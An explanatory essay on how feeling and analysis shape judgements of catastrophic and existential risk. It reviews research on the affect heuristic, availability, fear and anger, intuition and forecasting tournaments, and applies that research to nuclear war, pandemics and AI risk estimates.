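# Feeling and analysis in judging catastrophic risk

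## What it means to feel a risk and to analyse it

Psychologists who study risk distinguish between analysing a danger, with evidence and probabilities, and feeling it. Most of their research concerns everyday hazards such as smoking, pesticides or nuclear power plants, but the distinction also matters for far larger dangers. A catastrophic risk is a risk of global harm, such as from a nuclear war or a severe pandemic. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. No one has lived through the worst of these events, so anyone who thinks about them must settle, knowingly or not, how far to reason about them with detachment and how far to let them feel real.

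Suppose two people consider the same danger, such as a war this century that kills most of humanity. One puts the chance at 10% and feels nothing, while the other puts it at 1% and cannot sleep. Neither the number nor the feeling shows that either person judges well. The calm person might have reached 10% through months of reading or picked it up from colleagues. The sleepless person might have understood that a 1% chance of such a war still amounts to tens of millions of expected deaths, or might have watched a frightening film. To assess their judgment, an observer would have to know where each number came from, whether each feeling responds to the facts, what each person does next and whether they can keep doing it.

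The number each of them gives is a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim. Psychologists call the feeling affect, which *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines as a felt quality of goodness or badness that a person may or may not notice. It can be much fainter than fear. Affective engagement with a risk means thinking about it in a way that makes it feel real and stirs emotion. Analytic reasoning means deliberate, explicit reasoning with evidence, probabilities and arguments.

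Fear that comes from thinking about a pandemic is integral to a judgement about pandemics. Gloom left over from a quarrel at breakfast is incidental to that judgement, but can still shift it. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which people who had just read sad newspaper articles gave higher risk estimates for floods, disease and other causes of death than people who had read happy ones.

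Stated belief is what a person concludes and would assert after explicit reasoning. Gut-level belief is what the person spontaneously expects and feels to be true, whatever they would say if asked. A calm person who states a 10% chance of catastrophe may still expect life to go on as before at gut level. The philosopher Tamar Gendler coined the word "alief" for a related state, an automatic bundle of image, feeling and impulse that can conflict with what a person believes. In her example, a visitor steps onto the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, fully believes that the floor will hold, and trembles. The trembling does not reflect an estimate of the chance of falling. A gap between feeling and stated probability is therefore hard to interpret, because a person whose stomach turns may really doubt the number or may have only an alief.

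### Two systems

The standard explanation for such gaps is that people have two ways of thinking. In the popular account, System 1 is fast, automatic and emotional, while System 2 is slow and logical and corrects System 1's mistakes. *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2004) applies a version of this idea to danger. It describes an "analytic system" that uses rules such as the probability calculus, and an "experiential system" that uses images and associations linked to feeling by experience. People use the experiential system to sense that a dark street is unsafe.

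Two of the psychologists who built the theory reject much of its popular form. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) replaced the labels System 1 and System 2 with Type 1 and Type 2 processes, because the old labels suggest two single places in the brain. A Type 1 process runs by itself and does not need working memory, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about. A Type 2 process needs working memory and allows hypothetical thinking. For example, a person can suppose that a war has begun and follow the consequences, while keeping the supposition separate from what is real. In their account, a Type 1 process supplies a default answer, and Type 2 thinking may or may not intervene. Speed, consciousness and proneness to bias tend to go with one type or the other but do not define it. Evans and Stanovich consider it a fallacy that Type 1 processes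 cause all biases and Type 2 processes produce all correct answers.

Some critics go further and hold that a single kind of process can explain the evidence. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, challenges the assumption that only deliberation can produce certain answers. A 2026 paper, *Emotion Beyond Bias*, notes that careful versions of the theory no longer equate Type 1 with emotion and Type 2 with reason. Whichever account is right, knowing which mode of thought produced a judgement is not enough to tell that the judgement is good.

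Slovic and colleagues add that each mode depends on the other, and that analysis does not work well without guidance from feeling. The best-known evidence comes from a card game that the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his collaborators gave to healthy people and to patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex. Players drew from four decks. Two paid $100 a card but had occasional losses large enough to lose players money in the long run, while the other two paid $50 and were safer. Both groups avoided the $100 decks right after a loss, but the patients went back sooner and often went bankrupt, although they understood the game and wanted to win. The healthy players' skin showed a stress response before they drew from a risky deck, but the patients' skin did not.

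Loewenstein and colleagues, who recount the experiment, point out that the result depends on the design of the decks. If the risky decks had paid better on average, the patients would have won more than the healthy players, whose fear would have kept them away from those decks. They suspect that fear has a similar effect on retirement savings, which many employees have kept in safe bonds while shares returned far more. The game shows that people use feeling as a signal, which helps them only when the frightening option is also the worse one.

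Deliberation has a mixed record too. Researchers often measure it with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short test of whether a person checks and overrides a tempting wrong answer. (A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind as the price of the ball, but the right answer is five.) *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) found that people with higher scores more often made choices that fit Bayesian inference, the rule for combining pieces of evidence into a probability. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* (2023) examined how people use base rates, the background frequency of a thing, and found a drawback. High scorers made smaller errors, but these leaned in one direction, with a mean of −11.9, while low scorers' larger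 errors mostly cancelled out, leaving a mean of −0.66. A group of reflective people may therefore agree closely with one another and still be wrong in the same way.

### The affect heuristic

*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) gives the most influential account of how feeling enters judgements of risk. It proposes that people associate good or bad feelings with their images of things, and that when asked how risky something is, they use their overall feeling as a heuristic, or mental shortcut, because this is easier than weighing the pros and cons.

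The proposal that people judge risk and benefit from one feeling explains an old puzzle, which is why their ratings of the two move in opposite directions. People rate vaccines and antibiotics as high in benefit and low in risk, and food additives as low in benefit and high in risk. Yet actual risk and benefit should rise together if they are related at all, since societies tend to forbid activities that are dangerous and useless. If both ratings come from one feeling, whatever a person likes will seem both useful and safe.

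Finucane and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. In one experiment, 54 psychology students in Australia rated 23 hazards, from bicycles to explosives, for their risk and their benefit to society. Twenty-eight of them had 5.2 seconds per item, with a countdown clock on the screen, and the other 26 had no time limit. Time pressure leaves less room for analysis, so it should have strengthened the inverse link between perceived risk and benefit. The link was modestly stronger under time pressure, with an average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings of −0.45, compared with −0.33 without it. The difference was on the border of statistical significance even by a lenient one-tailed test.

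In the other experiment, 213 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text covered only risk or only benefit. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't mention benefits. Individual answers were much less consistent than the averages. The texts moved the intended rating in only half the trials, and in those trials the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, didn't change 31% of the time, and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

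This second experiment has held up. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Texts about high risk lowered the rating of benefit by about 1.0 point, texts about low risk raised it by 0.7, and texts about high benefit lowered the rating of risk by 0.6. Texts about low benefit did not raise the rating of risk. Efendic and colleagues suggest that reading about small benefits stirs little feeling, or that people know that useless technologies are seldom dangerous. They did not repeat the time-pressure experiment, which remains the weaker of the two.

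The experiments show that information about one quality affects judgements of another, but neither team showed that feeling causes this effect. A reader might instead infer that a closely regulated industry must be worth having, or might take "risky" to mean "bad".

The size of the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit depends heavily on what researchers correlate. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) had Swedish adults rate 64 activities. They found almost the same link when one group rated only risks and a separate group rated only benefits, so the link does not come from rating both together. In *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic*, Watson, Zizzo and Fleming (2016) asked British consumers about a single real activity, the unlawful downloading of music and e-books.

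| What the correlation compares | Correlation between judged risk and judged benefit |
|---|---|
| Average ratings of many hazards | −0.75 (Finucane and colleagues, no time pressure); −0.85 (Skagerlund and colleagues) |
| One person's ratings of many hazards, averaged over people | −0.33 (Finucane and colleagues, no time pressure); −0.50 (Skagerlund and colleagues) |
| Different people's ratings of one hazard | −0.12 on average (Finucane and colleagues, no time pressure); −0.15 for music and −0.20 for e-books (Watson and colleagues) |

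The large figures in the top row partly reflect the choice of items. The Swedish list ranged from cocaine and smoking to reading and drinking water. Even a perfectly informed judge would rate cocaine as riskier and less beneficial than water, so an inverse link does not prove error. The bottom row is the closest match for disagreements about one particular danger, and the link there is weak.

If the inverse link came from unreflective thinking, reflective people should show less of it. Skagerlund and colleagues found that, among 41 university students, those who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test had a weaker inverse link, even after an adjustment for general intelligence. A much larger study found the opposite pattern. In *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021) surveyed 3,228 Swedes about vaccination, stem cells, pesticides, food additives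 and plant gene technology, and measured their need for cognition, a person's own report of how much they enjoy effortful thinking. They expected people high in need for cognition to judge risk and benefit more independently. For vaccination, however, the correlation between harm and benefit to humans was −0.60 among these people and +0.34 among people low in need for cognition. The other technologies showed the same reversal.

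The low scorers may not have weighed harms and benefits especially carefully. They rated both just above the middle of the scale, and a habit of ticking similar numbers would produce a positive correlation by itself. The result for people who enjoy analysis is harder to explain away. Sleboda and Lagerkvist connect it with motivated reasoning, in which people use their reasoning skills to build a consistent case for the side they already favour. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because enjoying analysis differs from scoring well on a test of it, but the idea that thoughtful people don't show the inverse link is poorly supported.

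### Risk as feelings

The affect heuristic is a theory of how feeling shapes what people believe about a risk. Loewenstein and colleagues proposed a different theory, the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, to explain cases in which people's feelings about a risk conflict with their beliefs and they act on the feelings.

"Risk as Feelings" distinguishes anticipated from anticipatory emotions. Anticipated emotions are those a person expects to have later, such as regret over a lost bet. Theories of rational choice can easily include them as one more consequence to weigh. Anticipatory emotions are feelings the person has now about what may happen, such as dread or anxiety. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that these depend on how vividly the person can picture the outcome, how close it is in time, and whether they have experienced anything similar. Anticipatory emotions respond only weakly to probability,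 which is one cause of probability neglect, the tendency to react to how terrible an outcome is while paying little attention to how likely it is. Explicit assessments of risk depend instead on likelihood and severity. Because their causes differ, feeling and assessment can diverge, and when they do, feeling often determines behaviour.

People's feelings about a risk can differ from their analysis of it. This is clearest in people with phobias, many of whom know that the thing they fear is harmless but fear it anyway. Milder differences are common. Many people fear plane crashes, which they recognise as very unlikely, but feel little about car accidents, which are more likely to hurt them.

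The two accounts lead to different expectations about the calm person with the 10% estimate. If that person were judging by the affect heuristic, the absence of dread should have pulled the estimate down. It has stayed at 10%, so the estimate and the feeling probably have different sources, as Loewenstein and colleagues would expect. A war decades away that no one can picture arouses little fear. Their hypothesis also implies that this person may do very little about the danger, whatever the estimate. The literature uses the phrase "risk as feelings" for both ideas. In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005) use it for fast, instinctive reactions to danger in general, and use the affect heuristic to describe people's reliance on those reactions.

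### Four senses of better judgement

Which of the two people judges better depends on what one wants from judgement, and there are at least four things to want.

Responding well to a catastrophic risk requires accurate probabilities. A person's probabilities are accurate in this sense if about one in ten of the events to which they give a 10% chance happen. It also requires a sense of how bad the event would be that bears some relation to its size. This is difficult at large scales, where people tend towards scope insensitivity and value a harm almost the same however many people it affects. Good choices also depend on what can be done and what it costs. Because these risks last for decades, people who work on them need to be able to keep reasoning and working for a long time.

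A person can have any of these without the others. The sleepless person might be right about both the 1% and the horror of it, yet after three months be unable to finish reading a report. The calm person might overestimate the danger tenfold and still choose well, because a small precaution against the loss of most of humanity is worth taking whether the probability is 1% or 10%. Or the calm person might have the probability exactly right and treat it as trivia.

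Much of the disagreement about whether people should "feel" large risks comes from confusing how feeling affects their estimates, their choices, and how they hold up over the years. Someone who praises fear because it gets people to act is making a claim about choices, and evidence that fear inflates probability estimates does not refute it. The experiments on the affect heuristic measured how people rated risks and benefits, but not whether they chose well, let alone how they held up over time.

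### Why no one can score a forecast of extinction

People can compare ordinary forecasters by scoring their forecasts once the outcome is known. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of human extinction this century and another gives 1%. If extinction does not happen, they score 0.01 and 0.0001. If it does, they score 0.81 and 0.98, so the 10% forecast does better. Since nobody would be left to calculate that second pair of scores, any comparison people can make will favour the lower forecast, whether or not it was the better estimate.

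Surviving the century would be weak evidence that the risk was low. If the true risk is 10%, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the century, and if it is 1%, the chance is 99%. Survival should therefore shift the odds towards the lower estimate by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. A person who began undecided between the two estimates would be about 52% confident in the lower one by the end of the century.

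Catastrophes short of extinction are somewhat easier to judge because people can learn from past wars and pandemics, but there have been too few to show which careful forecasters are better. The evidence on whether feeling or analysis serves people better here has to be indirect, and it is of three kinds.

Researchers can study how people judge smaller risks, such as those of a food preservative, where the judgements can be checked against outcomes. But the findings may not apply to the end of civilisation, because habits that work well for familiar hazards may fail where people have no experience to draw on. Researchers can also test whether estimates are consistent, which doesn't require waiting for an outcome. Someone who gives extinction a higher probability by 2050 than by 2100 has made a mistake, and so has someone whose estimate changes with the wording of the question. But consistent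 estimates can still be wrong, and a person who calmly puts the risk at 10% and one who loses sleep over a 1% risk would both pass the test.

For much of the rest, the only evidence is self-report, especially on how years of attention to these risks affect a person. People know things about their own sleep, motivation and doubts that no experiment has measured, but they know less about the causes. Someone who reports that fear sharpened their thinking cannot observe how they would have thought without it. Self-reports may also miss people who found the fear unbearable and left the field before anyone asked them about it.

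## Estimating how likely a catastrophe is

People asked to estimate the chance of a nuclear war this century may well think of a number before doing any arithmetic. For about fifty years, psychologists have studied where these first guesses come from, mostly by asking people about far more common causes of death.

### Ease of recall

According to the availability heuristic, people judge how often something happens by how easily examples come to mind. In the classic illustration, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked Americans about 41 causes of death. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also exaggerated particular causes, such as tornadoes, which they thought killed more people than asthma. Asthma in fact killed about twenty times as many. Local newspapers had a similar slant, reporting homicides 9.6 times as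 often as suicides, although suicides were more common. The textbook lesson is that dramatic news distorts people's sense of danger.

Half of that lesson has failed to replicate. The 1978 team never tested statistically whether people misjudged dramatic and undramatic deaths differently. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, ran that test and added later data from Germany and Switzerland. The media overstated dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people's estimates were distorted in the same way only in the American data, and the combined evidence favoured no such distortion in their estimates. People seem to rely on deaths among those they know. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, found that such cases best predicted estimates of frequency, while feeling had more influence on how risky a cause of death seemed.

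The idea that ease itself matters has also been questioned. In the standard experiment, some participants recall a few examples of their own assertiveness, which is easy, and others recall many, which is hard. If ease matters, those who find recall hard should rate themselves as less assertive. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a post on a blog that audits published psychology, reports that this effect did not appear in a large national sample or in a preregistered replication. Of 128 published tests of ease of recall, 83% gave a significant result, but the blog's statistical model implies that only about 8% of all the tests researchers ran, including unpublished ones, would have done so. The evidence for a few findings, such as one on how expensive a shop seems, looked stronger.

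People may estimate everyday dangers fairly well because they know someone who had a stroke and nobody who died in a tornado. They have no such sample for human extinction, so their examples have to come from films, history and the news, which they appear to discount when they can draw on people they know. The studies covered only familiar causes of death, so it is unclear whether people's estimates of extinction risk follow those sources.

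### Dread and the unknown

Researchers have also studied what makes a hazard seem risky. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues had people rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as whether the risk is voluntary and whether it kills many people at once. The ratings clustered into two factors. "Dread risk" covers hazards that people see as catastrophic and fatal and fear at a gut level. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that seem new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood.

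Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online. They found the same two factors and almost the same ranking of hazards, but dread carried more weight than in the original study. Participants gave nuclear power an average risk score of 64, second only to handguns at 77. They gave motor vehicles 50, although cars kill far more people than nuclear power does.

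Dread explains individual estimates less well than it explains group averages. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, confirmed both factors in the averaged ratings of 382 people, but found only modest support for them in individual ratings. Someone who rates nuclear power as riskier than driving may be thinking of a disaster that has not happened yet, which accident statistics can't capture, so a high risk score does not necessarily reflect a mistaken probability. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and dangerous AI have most of the features that make a hazard score high on both factors, so we can reasonably expect them to feel risky. They would feel about as risky whether the chance were 1% or 10%.

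### Fear and anger

A danger can arouse unpleasant emotions other than dread, and not all of them raise estimates of risk. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of what would happen to them and preferred safe options, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and preferred gambles. Estimates differed in the same way when the researchers induced the emotions by having students write about things that frightened or angered them. Lerner and Keltner attribute the difference to frightened people feeling uncertain and powerless, while angry people feel sure of what happened and able to act.

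About two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues showed a national sample of 973 Americans news material chosen to arouse either fear or anger about terrorism (*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, 2003). The fear group gave higher estimates of risk than the anger group and planned more precautions. On average, respondents estimated about a one in five chance that terrorists would hurt them within a year. Almost none were hurt, so the anger group's lower estimates were closer to the truth. However, anger had given them no information about terrorists, and it would have misled them before an actual attack.

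*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) pooled 136 results from 9,544 people. Fear was associated with higher estimates of risk and more cautious choices. The correlation was small to moderate, averaging 0.22, and varied widely between studies for reasons the meta-analysis mostly could not identify. If the pattern extends to global risks, someone furious at reckless generals might put the chance of war lower than someone frightened of them, even if both have read the same reports.

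### The case for trusting intuition

In *Feeling the Future*, Pham, Lee and Stephen (2012) report eight studies in which people who trusted their feelings predicted events better than people who did not. They call this the "emotional oracle effect", and suggest that it occurs because people absorb far more about their surroundings than they can put into words, and a feeling of rightness summarises what they have absorbed.

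To vary how much participants trusted their feelings, six of the studies had them describe either two occasions when trusting their feelings had worked out, which is easy, or ten, which is hard and should make people doubt their feelings. Participants then made a prediction.

| Prediction | People | Correct with high trust in feelings | Correct with low trust in feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic presidential nominee, 2008 | 229 | 71.9% | 63.9% |
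| Box-office ranking of three films | 171, including comparison groups | 47.5% | 24.4% |
| Local weather in two days, 2009 | 52 | 47.1% | 27.8% |
| Local weather in two days, 2011 | 175, including comparison groups | 53.9% | 21.4% |

The 2011 weather study is the most persuasive. Participants in different places were predicting different weather, so a group could not easily have done better just by favouring one answer. The study also had a comparison group, which wrote about Google searches and scored 34.6%, between the other two groups. In the election study everyone was predicting a single event, so anything that tilted the high-trust group towards Barack Obama would have made its members look like better forecasters, as Pham and colleagues acknowledge.

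Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Pham and colleagues report a difference with p below 0.02 for the 2009 weather study. That figure matches a test that treats the low-trust group's 27.8% as an exact benchmark, although it came from only 18 people. An ordinary comparison of the two groups gives a p-value of about 0.18. The same comparison for the election gives about 0.19, assuming groups of equal size. The method of inducing trust also relies on the ease-of-recall effect, which has replicated poorly, and no one appears to have independently replicated the oracle studies.

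Even if the effect is real, its limits matter for catastrophic risk. High trust in feelings gave no significant advantage in predicting the weather two weeks ahead, or the weather in Beijing and Melbourne. It helped people predict football only if they knew the sport well. Pham and colleagues conclude that feelings help only where a person has had the chance to learn what predicts the outcome, and nobody has had the chance to learn what predicts the end of civilisation.

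The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis proposed that people make complex choices better after a distraction, because unconscious thought can handle more information than conscious thought. In his experiments, people read a long list of facts about several cars or flats and then either deliberated or did an unrelated task before choosing. In six experiments by supporters of the theory, 62% of distracted people chose the best option, compared with 31% of those who had deliberated.

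Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, tested 399 students under the conditions that supporters of unconscious thought theory had identified as ideal. Each student saw twelve facts about each of four options, and made one choice after thinking it over and another after three minutes of word puzzles. The students chose correctly 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% after the puzzles, a difference that was not significant. The team calculated that the data were 7.83 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. They also pooled 61 published results and found a small average advantage for distraction of 0.15 standard deviations, which fell to 0.018 after a correction for unpublished studies. Replication Index's *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (2022) found that the number of papers on the theory had slowly fallen since 2011,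 while citations were still rising.

Deliberation did not help in the large test either. Students who could take as long as they liked spent only 23 seconds on average, and those who had to wait three minutes, with no new information to work on, did no better.

### When intuition can be skilled

Doctors and firefighters can sometimes tell at a glance what is wrong. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied experts who rely on it, together concluded that such impressions deserve trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues predict what happens, and the person must have had long practice in it with rapid, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* gives similar requirements for expertise in general. People can feel just as sure of a bad intuition as of a good one, so confidence is not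 a reason to trust an intuition.

Nuclear war fails both tests. Leaders' decisions in a crisis depend on personalities, alliances and accidents that never recur in the same combination. The feedback is also nearly useless, because a crisis that ends peacefully could have had a 1% or a 30% chance of war. A diplomat who has lived through five such crises may have learned to sense how the other side bargains, but has learned little about how often such crises lead to war.

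Pandemics partly meet the conditions for reliable intuition. Outbreaks are frequent, and field epidemiologists learn within weeks whether their early suspicions were right, so their intuition about whether a cluster of cases will spread is worth consulting. But no one has experience with a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, or with one engineered in a laboratory.

People who build AI systems also get quick feedback, since they can test a new model within hours. But the systems change so fast that habits learned on one generation may mislead them about the next. Their unease about a particular model may rest on something they have seen, and it is worth finding out what it was. They have had no feedback on whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, so their intuitive estimates of that risk have no similar basis.

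### What accurate forecasters do

The best evidence for analysis comes from forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events in world politics, such as a leader losing office by a certain date, and organisers scored their estimates with the Brier score. The most accurate volunteers became known as superforecasters.

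*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) compared 743 forecasters over two years. Accuracy correlated at roughly 0.15 with scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, 0.1 with active open-mindedness (the readiness to look for evidence against one's own view), and a little over 0.2 with scores on a test of abstract reasoning. How often people revised their forecasts predicted accuracy much better, at nearly 0.5. Some of this correlation must reflect effort, and some the advantage of having read more recent news, so someone who decides to update more often cannot count on gaining as much accuracy as the correlation suggests.

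In *Small Steps to Accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) found that the best forecasters made frequent, small changes to their estimates, while weaker ones tended either to repeat their first answer or to make rare, large changes. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a training module, about an hour long, that taught people to start from a base rate, among other things. The training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments, and forecasters who mentioned comparable past cases in their written reasons were more accurate.

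These effects are modest, but they come from real events with known outcomes. Apart from eight small studies, the case for intuition has no such evidence. However, the questions mostly closed within a year and often had many precedents, whereas human extinction has none.

### Where careful analysts disagree

In 2022 a tournament tested whether the same methods could get people to agree on the largest risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four months of work by 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They forecast alone and then in teams, and earned rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce shared estimates, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reported at the time that they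 did not.

According to Longterm Wiki's summary, by the end the typical expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and the typical superforecaster gave 9%. A catastrophe meant an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a few years. The two groups were proportionally further apart on extinction, at 6% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, they gave 3% and 0.38%, an eightfold difference. Few people changed their minds much, despite months of argument with others who were trying hard to be right.

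Those forecasts are now four years old, and some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
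|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' better forecasts on these four questions are only weak evidence that they were also right about extinction. On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, that would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But one surprise, the speed at which language models improved, explains most of all four results, so together they count for little more than a single question. The experts also made large errors elsewhere. They expected machines to be capturing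 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, when the real figure was 0.01 million.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of existential risk, so the scores can't be used to decide whose extinction estimates to trust. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, people who were better at predicting what other participants would say tended to give lower estimates of risk. They understood their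 peers, who may all have been wrong about the risk.

Careful people can disagree widely because their analyses start from different premises about how the world works. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests on a popular podcast made about AI. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly over forecasts and what causes what. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree on what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues note that when an earlier project brought opposing experts together for months, their views converged little.

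Analytic training can also change an estimate without settling whether it was right: a lesson on expected value has lowered people's estimates of extinction.

### A procedure for making an estimate

The evidence supports doing the analysis first and consulting the gut afterwards. Nuclear war shows how this might work.

The first step is to estimate a base rate. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since August 1945. If an event has not occurred in n years, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, estimates its chance in the next year as 1/(n + 2), which here is 1/83, or 1.2%. Applied through the end of 2100, with the yearly chance falling after each year without an attack, the formula gives a 47% chance of at least one nuclear attack. Another common formula, which gives more initial weight to very low rates, puts the chance at 28%. Even the base rate therefore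 depends on a choice of formula, which readers can't see if a report gives only one of these figures.

A nuclear attack need not be a global catastrophe, so the second step is to break the question into parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(attack) × P(all-out war, given an attack) × P(a tenth of humanity dies, given all-out war)

Someone who judges the last two factors to be 1 in 5 and 1 in 2 gets an estimate between 2.8% and 4.7%. Someone who halves both factors gets between 0.7% and 1.2%. Neither pair of judgements has much data behind it, but the two people can see that they disagree about escalation and survival, and can read about those topics. They can also ask several others to work through the same steps independently and take the median, the one change that clearly helped in the 2022 tournament.

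Decomposition counts only the routes to disaster that someone has thought of, so gut feelings can help reveal what it missed. In McKinsey's *Strategic decisions*, an interview with Klein and Kahneman, Klein advises treating a gut feeling as data that still needs deliberate checking. If an estimate of 3% feels far too low, the person should ask what the feeling is about. It might be a false alarm that leads to a launch, or an arms treaty that has lapsed. If the calculation left that out, the estimate should change by as much as the evidence warrants. If 3% feels absurdly high, the reason may be a real safeguard, or only that life has always gone on as normal.

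Sometimes a person can find no reason for their feeling about a risk. The feeling may then come from a bad night or an alarming film, so it helps to check whether it is still there a few days later. Averaging it into the estimate would let a passing mood affect the result. After that, the person mostly makes small revisions as evidence arrives. Someone who already expects to raise the estimate next month should raise it now.

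## Comparing gut belief with stated belief

When someone states a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe but plans and sleeps as if it were zero, the argument may be sound and their feelings may not yet reflect it. Or they may have sensed a flaw in the argument that they can't yet name.

*Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, makes the fullest case for blaming the feelings. Carlsmith, who worked on AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discusses existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. He calls this catastrophe "doom", and people in the field write its probability as p(doom). He had noticed that many people became far more worried about doom when a company released a much better model, such as GPT-4. That makes sense for people who were surprised by the progress, but less sense for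 those who, like Carlsmith, had expected it.

### Why feelings lag behind

Carlsmith first heard about AI risk in 2013 and laughed. He later took the argument seriously, but he couldn't picture what it described. Nuclear war made him think of flames and charred cities, and pandemics made him think of hazmat suits and body bags. For AI he could think only of microscopic robots, which he was bad at imagining. When he asked someone at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute how to imagine an AI killing them, the man answered "whirling knives". At the time, Carlsmith treated his calm as an important sign that the argument might be wrong.

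He came to give that sign less weight, partly by thinking about war and death. Some young men who went to war dreaming of glory might have said beforehand that the trenches would be unpleasant and that friends would die, but they did not expect it at gut level. Carlsmith quotes the AI researcher Katja Grace, who compares calling AI risk abstract to calling the Second World War abstract in 1935, when it was abstract only in people's minds. Everyone knows that they will die, yet a doctor's estimate in months can shake a person as if the fact were new, even though their earlier calm was never evidence that they would not die.

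Both examples involve events that were certain or nearly certain. They show that people can stay calm about something true, so calm is weak evidence against a danger. But people also stay calm about many things that never happen, so the examples don't show that the danger from AI is real.

Carlsmith's examples from AI are more telling, because they concern events he had expected. In April 2023 researchers published a paper about 25 AI agents that lived in a small simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party. Seeing the picture of the town made him more inclined to believe that he lives in a simulation himself. Yet he would already have thought it very likely that someone would build such a thing, and a friend had predicted it months earlier. He borrows the phrase "noticing your non-confusion" for moments when a person feels surprised at a gut level even though their explicit beliefs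 were right. He takes the surprise as a sign that his gut-level beliefs did not reflect information he already had.

### The expected-credence rule

Probability theory offers a check on this kind of lag. Suppose someone will soon learn whether E is true, where E might be "the next AI model is alarmingly capable". A catastrophe can happen with E or without it, so:

P(catastrophe) = P(E) × P(catastrophe | E) + P(not E) × P(catastrophe | not E)

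The upright bar means "given". If the person learns that E is true, their credence should become P(catastrophe | E), and if they learn that E is false, it should become P(catastrophe | not E). The right-hand side is therefore the average of the credences they might soon hold, weighted by how likely each is. A credence today must equal its expected future value, and this holds for any number of possible discoveries.

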